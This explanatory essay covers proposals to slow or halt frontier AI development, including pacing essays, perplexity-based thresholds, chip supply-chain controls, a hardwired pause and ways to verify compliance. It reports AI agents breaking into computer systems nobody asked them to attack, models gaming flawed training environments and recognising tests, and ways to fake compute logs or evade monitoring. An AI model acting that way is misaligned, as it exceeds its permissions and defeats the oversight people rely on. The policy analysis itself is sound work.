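Under a ban, researchers might never learn how to build a superintelligence safely, because nobody could build the models they needed to test. The heads of several leading AI companies would rather keep building more capable models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support, according to Alberto, though some committed to little. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right", as quoted in Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

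### Why Amodei changed his mind

When the 2023 open letter asked developers to pause for six months, Amodei thought they could have done little with the time. Models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong.

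Amodei gives two reasons for wanting to slow down now. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. The second is that over the summer, AI agents from more than one company broke into computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. They did little damage, but he worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

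Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability would "greatly reduce" the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. Whether he is right depends on how long alignment will take. Suppose superintelligence would arrive in three years and slowing development postpones it to five. The delay would let researchers solve alignment in time if they need four years, but it wouldn't affect whether they finish first if they need one year or twenty. Someone who thinks they need between two and six years, with every length in that range equally likely, would expect the delay to cut the chance that superintelligence arrives first from 75% to 25%. If the range is instead zero to twenty years, the chance falls only from 85% to 75%. Amodei's claim is therefore most plausible if researchers are already fairly close to a solution, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic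 has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence is some evidence that they aren't.

### Three steps and a speed limit

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company with much the same access as its employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Some banks already have government supervisors working alongside their staff. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check what the other is doing.

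In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a possible American law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also regulate the overall pace of frontier development and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is very critical of the essay, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. It also reports that Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

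A fixed waiting period would matter most if self-improvement became very fast. In Chalmers's example, each doubling of machine speed comes sooner than the last. If the designers had to wait 90 days after each doubling before using the faster machines, they could achieve at most about four doublings a year. The limit would be looser in practice, because a company could keep working with its previous model during the wait.

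Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what qualifies. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a way to reduce this problem. They would limit the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, and would exempt only narrow kinds of safety and product work. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than exempt real capabilities research.

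American companies' lead over Chinese ones also limits how much they could slow down. Amodei accepts that if they slowed by more than this lead, Chinese projects that hadn't slowed would pull ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the lead at six or seven months, well short of the year or two he hopes to gain. But Chinese developers learn from American models and methods, and the article estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so the slowdown would probably use up only part of the lead. A delay of several months therefore looks feasible without China, though a delay of two years probably isn't.

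Many Americans may also never think the US lead is large enough to allow a slowdown. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer.

### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI's proposal depends less on waiting. In September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued that developers could not keep scaling up "at maximum speed for much longer" (Mink, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*). Fortune (2026) reported that the company also admitted it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles for the whole industry.

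One principle is that society should limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Society could relax the limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The other principle is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the test would mainly be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

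Altman and Brockman would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gives every correct next word a probability of ¼ has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. It would also score 4 if it gave half the correct words a probability of ½ and the other half ⅛, since ½ × ⅛ = 1/16 and the square root of 16 is 4. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

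OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Pachocki, gives the logarithm of perplexity for the company's models on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics when it reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct token rose only from 37% to 40% and then to 47%, even though their abilities differed greatly.

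Pachocki says it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability would be about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be. Developers could therefore use perplexity to choose a stopping point, but they couldn't say which abilities would appear beyond it. Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, because some of any text is unpredictable. Pachocki expects that near this floor, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence, so equal improvements wouldn't be equally safe.

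He would like developers to stop at a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the present method of reading the steps a model writes down while it reasons. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders can't check the published scores either, because they don't have OpenAI's internal code.

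### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes OpenAI's figures, offers to collaborate on shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own curve. He thinks that perplexity is an excellent research tool but that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most serious limitation is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards it for solving problems. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Kaplan compared OpenAI's models using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks.

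| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining results, but their capability scores were 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the heights of the two companies' curves are not comparable, because each company tests its models on its own data.

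These examples come from a period when pretraining mattered unusually little. Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but have improved a lot since GPT-5.3. A perplexity limit would therefore have missed most of the progress up to late 2025, but would probably catch more of today's.

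Kaplan also thinks developers could make their scores look worse while giving up almost nothing. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that doesn't use the letter Z. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the model gives each of these a probability of 10⁻⁴³. This adds about 0.1 to its log-perplexity, so a model that would otherwise score 0.76 scores 0.86, most of the way back to GPT-4's score, without becoming noticeably less useful. An auditor could catch this trick by testing the model on text with no Zs, but would have to think of every other trick too.

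Kaplan's remaining objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in artificial environments, and if one rewards the wrong thing, the model may learn to pursue the reward instead of doing what people want. Anthropic has thousands of these environments, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the company's evidence that flawed environments contributed to some of the recent incidents. Models with more pretraining have also done better on Anthropic's automated tests for misalignment. The score, where lower is better, falls from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan warns that models are also getting better at recognising tests, so some of this improvement may not be real.

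These are good objections to a rule that limits only perplexity, but Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan would measure the general ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors. Larsen and colleagues similarly think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing and worse than other ways of pacing, but could be part of a good system.

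Limits on training compute become weaker as algorithms improve. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a limit at that level would not have affected them. The draft treaty's limit is a hundred times lower, but algorithmic progress would weaken it too. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Zvi prefers a limit based on perplexity to one based on compute. Perplexity falls when training becomes more efficient, even if a developer uses no more chips.

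### What the companies have promised

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, together with Brockman for OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor what its models can do and whether they break into systems, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator would also check it, and an independent committee of the company's board would oversee the whole process. The leaders of Microsoft and several other companies attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

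The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and Hindustan Times reports that the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. But the accord sets no limit on capability, so a company could comply fully and still train its next model as fast as it liked.

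Anthropic has promised something closer to pacing. Amodei announced in his November essay that the company would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while it improved the model's alignment and security. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and related teams, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller experiments continue and will make up for some of the delay. Six weeks is less than an eighth of the shorter delay that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

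Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened, since no outsider saw the original schedule or will see training begin. It still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share sale prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators with access to training records could confirm whether the delay happened. Anthropic has begun working with some embedded evaluators, and Altman has promised that OpenAI will admit them too.

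Evaluators can report that a company has broken a promise, but they can't enforce it. Anthropic once committed not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. It dropped this commitment in 2026, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that, given the competition, following the rule blindly wouldn't make the world safer. Amodei himself now says that only a law can ensure widespread compliance.

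### Would slowing down change where development ends up?

Miotti argues that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat" and that only a worldwide prohibition would reduce it. If nobody can control a superintelligence, building one in 2032 instead of 2030 delays the same result by two years.

This objection is strongest against the proposed waiting periods. A 90-day wait ends whether or not researchers have learned anything. The objection is weaker against OpenAI's thresholds, which developers could not pass without adequate safeguards. OpenAI writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. If independent evaluators judged the safeguards, the thresholds could stop development for as long as a ban would. But if the companies judged their own safeguards, they would have a strong financial reason to find them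 adequate.

Miotti also assumes that extra time wouldn't make superintelligence much safer, the main point on which the two sides disagree. Amodei thinks careful choices can make the risks very small. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it. Anthropic tries to lead the industry so that its rivals will copy its safety practices, and Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. If even Anthropic's practices are far from good enough, as Zvi believes, its rivals could copy all of them and still build something they couldn't control.

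But slowing down might make a later halt easier. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the United States could begin with its own rules and then try to extend them to other countries. Inspectors would gain experience, and governments would have more time to negotiate. A government that couldn't get companies to wait 90 days would have little chance of enforcing the draft treaty.

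### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Other critics think the companies want rules that will keep them ahead, and a Chinese state newspaper has accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies". Tech Trenches points out that his second essay appeared 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and that the price rose about 7% that morning (though index funds also had to buy the shares that day). In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi reports another critic Nathan Calvin's list of things Anthropic has done that seem at odds with caution, including deals for $500 billion of compute and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied with a list of decisions that hurt Anthropic's business, such as delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He says Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding Mythos back from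 February to June.

Whatever the motives, the proposed rules would affect competition differently. Compulsory audits and evaluators would burden a small company more than Google, so they could protect the leaders unless the law exempted smaller developers. A capability limit would help the leaders' rivals, because the leaders would reach it first and have to wait while the others caught up. A waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier would also fall mainly on the leaders. Under such rules, the leaders could protect their position by getting the government to keep chips and model outputs from their rivals, and Amodei wants to keep export controls on China.

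Without such controls, rivals outside the rules would eventually reach the limit and could go past it. How long they would take depends mostly on how much compute they could get.

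## Whether the spread of AI puts a halt out of reach

More than a billion people use AI, but hardly any of them could train a better model. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while running it can take only a few. (He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, and is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) A halt would leave existing models in use, so it could work however many people run them. Its success would depend on who can get tens of thousands of chips, and on how long a violator would need that many.

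An episode in June 2026 shows why people confuse controlling existing models with controlling the training of new ones. The US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. Anthropic noted that people could already reproduce the vulnerability with rival systems. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* mentions this in arguing that no single regulator controls the AI race. The episode is good evidence that suspending one company's models achieves little. It is much weaker evidence about training, because building the next frontier model requires a data centre that is hard to hide.

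### What a frontier run needs

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at Stargate, a data centre in Texas that is larger than New York's Central Park. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the training run took more than 100,000 chips and probably four to six months. He adds that all of China has less of this hardware than OpenAI.

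Public figures for the power and cost of such a run are scarce, but the number of chips allows a rough estimate. An Nvidia H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling might double that. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 100,000 chips would use 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, they would cost $3.1 billion. If a chip lasts four years, a five-month run uses up about a tenth of its life, so the chips alone would account for over $300 million of the run's cost. Electricity, buildings, staff and failed experiments would add to that. Astra's chips are probably newer and more expensive than H100s, so these figures are more likely too low than too high.

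Few organisations can afford to develop frontier AI. There is no reliable public count, but a dozen seems a reasonable guess. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Musk's xAI probably could, as could a few Chinese companies if they pooled their chips. Smaller developers get within about a year of the frontier with far less hardware, but they do it partly by copying stronger models, and nobody would release stronger models during a halt.

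### Where chip production could stop

The supply chain for these chips depends on very few suppliers at nearly every step. As Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday explain in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print a chip's smallest features using extreme ultraviolet light. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Glass absorbs this kind of light, so the machines use mirrors instead of lenses, and ASML gets the mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. Earlier in the chain, only a few countries supply refined rare earths, and high-purity quartz comes from a handful of places.

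Chip factories buy the machines. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) names TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the Chinese company SMIC among the small group that can make cutting-edge chips. Companies such as Nvidia design chips for these factories, using software from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens and a design kit specific to each factory. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the chip working. Barnett notes that only a handful of suppliers make this memory.

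Governments could intervene at any of these steps, but some interventions would take effect sooner than others. Controls on ASML and Zeiss would mainly prevent new factories, because existing factories could keep printing chips with the machines they already have. An order to the existing factories or the memory suppliers would cut off new AI chips much sooner, probably within months. Factories are also a convenient place to inspect, because their operators have the designs of the chips they print, and inspectors could take finished chips apart to check them.

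China has tried hardest to build the whole chip supply chain at home. Fithian told Nautilus that China can make the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs components from abroad. Barnett points out that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. If China openly refused to stop, other countries could probably slow it down a lot, but Fithian thinks imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one with it.

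### Chips that cannot train

Stopping chip production does nothing about the chips that companies already own. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause", which tries to deal with both production and existing chips. The philosopher Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, described it to Nautilus as a temporary but durable stop to frontier training, lasting perhaps ten years.

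Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Training, unlike inference, requires calculating how much each weight contributed to an error. An inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed for that calculation, and manufacturers could also limit it to models that had passed safety tests. The most rigid version has one approved model's weights built into its circuits, so nobody can change them.

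Chips of this rigid kind already exist, but they don't appeal much to buyers because a better model soon makes them obsolete. Eichengreen and colleagues argue that a pause would remove this drawback. The industry is also moving toward specialised inference hardware for its own reasons. Nvidia bought the inference unit of the chip company Groq for $20 billion in December 2025, according to AI Central's *Tools For The Job*. However, Nvidia uses Groq's chips only to generate answers, and it still uses its ordinary graphics chips, which can also train models, to read prompts. Manufacturers would still have to design a chip that reads prompts quickly but is hard to use for training, even for a government's engineers.

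Once enough inference-only chips were available, owners would phase out the old chips, which can also train models. Suppose a government kept 100,000 registered chips, obeyed the rules for three years and then openly quit. If algorithms had meanwhile improved threefold a year, a training run that used to take five months would take less than six days (150 days divided by 27). Other countries would hardly have time to react. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes its title from nuclear diplomacy, where breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb. The 2015 agreement with Iran tried to keep that time long enough for others to respond, and phasing out training chips would serve the same purpose.

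The researchers think the pause could last "a decade or more", depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Eichengreen and colleagues list some weaknesses in the English version of their article, published in the Indian newspaper Mint. The pause might fail without a thorough census of existing chips, and the companies that own today's best models could become privileged monopolists. They would also allow internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training chips for declared, transparent work.

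Another weakness is that a model running on inference-only chips could still do research. Holliday says that AI couldn't improve itself by training new models on these chips, which is true if the chips work as intended. But a model could look for ways to train with fewer chips, and somebody with a hidden stock of old chips could use what it found. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. Allowing only approved models would help if those models were poor researchers, but the best models of late 2026 are already fairly good at research.

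### How quickly the requirement could fall

Better algorithms are the main threat to any halt that relies on counting chips. If a training run needs 100,000 chips today, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run of the same length needs

N = 100,000 / gᵗ

chips. If g is 3, about 1,200 chips are enough after four years. If g is 10, ten are enough, and those would fit in two servers. The draft treaty would leave groups of up to 16 chips unmonitored. The requirement would fall to 16 in about eight years at the slower rate and in less than four at the faster one.

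Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three well-known figures that nearly agree. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Amodei guessed about fourfold, and a study of AI prices found threefold. Their agreement counts for less because the price study measured the cost of running models, while Epoch measured the compute needed to train them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines the price study with three estimates based on training and gets about 2.5-fold, but warns that the available estimates differ by a factor of ten.

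Newer estimates that include the later stages of training tend to be higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year and an 80% chance that the truth lies between twofold and fiftyfold, but he says he might give a different answer on another day. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models with earlier ones that they matched using less compute. The yearly reductions in compute range from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, though the researchers consider the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the rate at 16-fold to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. By contrast, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a rate of only about 1.6-fold when the training data and model size stay the same.

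The table shows what some of these rates would mean if they continued unchanged and a run needs 100,000 chips now.

| Yearly improvement | Source | Chips needed after 4 years | Chips needed after 10 years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach, same data and model size | 15,000 | 900 | 19 |
| 2.5-fold | Tadepalli, mainly about inference | 2,600 | 10 | 9½ |
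| 3-fold | Genewein and colleagues, a cautious figure | 1,200 | 2 | 8 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 16- to 60-fold | MIRI, catching up with existing models | 1 or 2 | 1 | 2 to 3 |

Much of the disagreement comes from what people count. Gundlach's figure leaves out better training data, which Ho thinks explains most of the progress. Some of that data comes from stronger models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute used to train the original. MIRI's figure covers catching up with abilities that some model already has. A violator who wanted to go beyond the frontier during a halt would have no stronger model to copy, so the highest estimates probably exaggerate the danger. But Ho points out that some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress.

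### Progress without large experiments

A halt would slow algorithmic progress, because many improvements help only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced. In a tiny run of 10¹⁵ operations, the transformer did as well as the LSTM with about a sixth of the compute. With 30 times as many operations, it needed only a twenty-sixth. Extrapolated to 10²³ operations, the same trend gives the transformer an advantage of more than 20,000-fold. For someone limited to very small runs, a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 20, or about 1.35-fold a year.

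These results extrapolate a trend far beyond the experiments, the largest of which used about 10¹⁸ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the scale that matters. The experiments also didn't include improvements in data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the same findings to estimate progress with compute held at 10¹⁸ operations. Efficiency would then double about every 13 months, very roughly half the usual speed. Nearly all of this progress came from the switch to the transformer, and the rest was far slower. A halt might therefore hold for a long time and then fail because of a single invention.

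Researchers also need large runs to find out which ideas are good. People in the industry report that many ideas work in small experiments but disappoint at scale. Still, small experiments do produce useful innovations. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models of 2024. Developers had come up with about half of them using less computing power than eight H100s provide, and the draft treaty would let anyone keep the equivalent of 16 H100s without monitoring. Ho adds that AI improved considerably in the year before he wrote, although training compute hardly grew.

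If losing large experiments halved the speed of progress, Ho's tenfold rate would become about 3.2-fold (the square root of ten), and 16 chips would be enough after seven or eight years. That is short of the decade the hardwired pause is supposed to last. To reach a full decade, governments would probably have to restrict research as well. Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut the effort people put into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level.

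Suppose research effort fell to 10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold annual rate would become 1.26-fold, and a frontier run would still need 10,000 chips after ten years. But researchers often duplicate one another's work, so losing nine tenths of them would probably slow progress by less than nine tenths. If the speed of progress fell only with the square root of research effort, the annual rate would be about 2.1-fold and the requirement would drop to around 70 chips, which is still above the treaty's limit. A ten-year pause therefore looks possible if the research ban works, but it would take a good deal of luck without a working ban.

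These estimates assume that people do the research. Tadepalli models what happens when AI does more of it while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. Progress then speeds up indefinitely only if AI takes over research tasks fast enough and each chip does more research as the software improves. On the second condition, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, only just above the 2 needed to keep progress from slowing. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, though he stresses that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. His model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which a halt would take away. AI that does research could still make the decade much shorter, but nobody can say by how much.

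### Finding chips and checking what they do

Inspectors could catch a violator more easily if the violator needed more chips. A secret run with 100,000 chips would use as much power as a city. One with 1,200 would use about 1.7 megawatts, no more than some office buildings use, and ten chips would use about as much as two electric cars charging at home.

A register of chips would come first. Fithian thinks most chips would be easy to trace through factory records, sales and tax returns, since an American business that spends $10 million on computers will want to claim the deduction. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes getting production and sales records from the chip makers and comparing them with the chips each country declares. Satellite images and electricity use would be a further check. The hardest chips to find would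 be those smuggled without records and those in military data centres that governments don't want foreigners to enter.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because several small sites can train a model together over a network. Inspectors could begin at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Later, chips could report their own location by answering signals from servers in known places. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within a millisecond of the signal being sent must come from less than 150 kilometres away. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

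Inspectors would then have to check that registered chips weren't training a forbidden model. A data centre could log everything its chips do, and inspectors could rerun a random sample of entries on computers that both sides trust. Someone might hide a 1,200-chip run in a 100,000-chip data centre by faking 1.2% of the log. If rerunning a faked entry always exposes it, inspectors who checked 100 entries would miss the fraud 30% of the time (0.988¹⁰⁰), while those who checked 400 would miss it less than 1% of the time. Building computers that American and Chinese officials would both trust is harder than checking enough entries.

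Scher and Thiergart find limiting the connections between chips especially promising. A data centre might have groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Answering users' questions would need little data from outside links, since sending 100 words a second to each of a thousand users takes only about 0.6 megabytes a second. Groups that train a model together normally have to keep exchanging corrections to its weights, and the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte. At 0.6 megabytes a second, sending a terabyte would take nearly three weeks. But companies and smaller teams continue to publish ways of training with much less communication, so inspectors might have to keep tightening the limit.

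Another option is to attach to each chip a secure processor that could take snapshots of the chip's memory or block forbidden connections. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips, but they warned that most of the methods they studied needed years of development. Fithian said much the same in autumn 2026, when the tools were still in development.

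Choussat and Khoja reply that governments could rely on human inspectors while they wait. The United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's AI companies to question employees and read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs. Many of these records already exist, because companies log their experiments and often record what employees do on their screens. Inspectors would learn trade secrets, but Choussat and Khoja answer that spies can steal most of them anyway. This may be true, but it doesn't address the risk of cheating. The most valuable secrets are ways to train better models with less compute, so an inspector who took them home would reduce the compute needed to cheat.

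If neither side trusted any of these methods, Barnett suggests that countries could, as a last resort, switch off their AI chips and let rival inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. This would be easy to check, but people would lose most of the benefits of existing AI, and a halt would lose much of its political support as a result.

### Why research is harder to check

Research is harder to find than a data centre because an idea may exist only in somebody's head and a few files. The experiments that test it may need no more than eight chips, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Inspectors also have to judge what the research is for, which is harder than checking whether a chip is registered, because the same code might make a medical model cheaper or help somebody build a superintelligence.

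Scher lists 28 methods that might help. Governments could reward whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Besides interviewing researchers, as under the draft treaty, inspectors could review research plans in advance and pose as recruiters for illegal projects. An AI could read a company's code and report only that it contains a new training method, without showing the code to anyone. Inspectors could also test a company's permitted models for improvements that nobody can explain. Scher also includes lie detectors, although scientists haven't established that they work as a screening tool.

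Most of these methods depend on having few people to watch. Scher thinks the researchers who matter probably number in the tens of thousands at most, and a government that recruited the best of them for a secret project would have trouble explaining where they had gone. AI that can do research could remove this advantage, because a government can't interview every copy of a model, and some capable models run on home computers. But few people would object on privacy grounds if inspectors read everything such an AI wrote.

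No single method would catch every small project, but a halt might survive some cheating. A few people with eight chips could find a better algorithm but still be unable to train a frontier model with it. They would become dangerous once training one took few enough chips for them to hide, or if they passed the algorithm to a government with a secret stock of chips.

### Models that nobody could take back

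A halt would become much harder to enforce if models already in circulation could do the research needed to build a superintelligence, because inspectors would then have to monitor even the small clusters that can run them. Barnett therefore counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to develop one that can do great harm, even if it can't do such harm itself.

Deleting the model wouldn't solve this, because developers save many copies during training and spread them over many chips, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Barnett considers creating such a model, like algorithmic progress, almost impossible to reverse. A buildup of untracked chips would be difficult to reverse, while a government's refusal to admit inspectors could be reversed by its successor.

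If AI keeps taking over research at companies such as Anthropic, and open-weight models stay about a year behind the frontier, people could fairly soon download models that do much of this research. Barnett thinks there may be no clear warning, because nobody can say how much research ability is too much.

He recommends measures that governments could take now without halting anything. They could track existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and restrict exports of chipmaking machines. They could also have small customers rent computing power instead of buying chips, which would keep most of the hardware in a few large data centres. These steps would have relatively small downsides if a halt turned out to be unnecessary, and they would be much harder to take after the chips had spread.

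## Whether governments would agree and keep their word

Inspectors can check only what governments have agreed to. Oh Se-jung, a physicist and former president of Seoul National University, argued in the *Korea JoongAng Daily* in September 2026 that restrictions on AI face a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would do well if everyone kept their promises, but each side fears that the other will cheat and build a far more powerful model. He finds it unsurprising that the American and Chinese governments, which don't trust each other, oppose restrictions. In a true prisoner's dilemma, however, a government would break its promise even if it completely trusted its rival to keep its own. Whether superintelligence creates that dilemma depends on how dangerous governments think it is.

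### Racing and halting as a game

Suppose two countries each decide whether to halt or race. If one builds superintelligence alone, it gains 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, they share the lead, which is worth 5 to each. A mutual halt is also worth 5 to each. A catastrophe costs each of them 100, and it happens with probability p if anyone races, whether one country does or both. These numbers are invented, but they show what the decision depends on. One country's expected results are:

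| | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | 5 | −100p |
| **Race** | 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p | 5(1 − p) − 100p = 5 − 105p |

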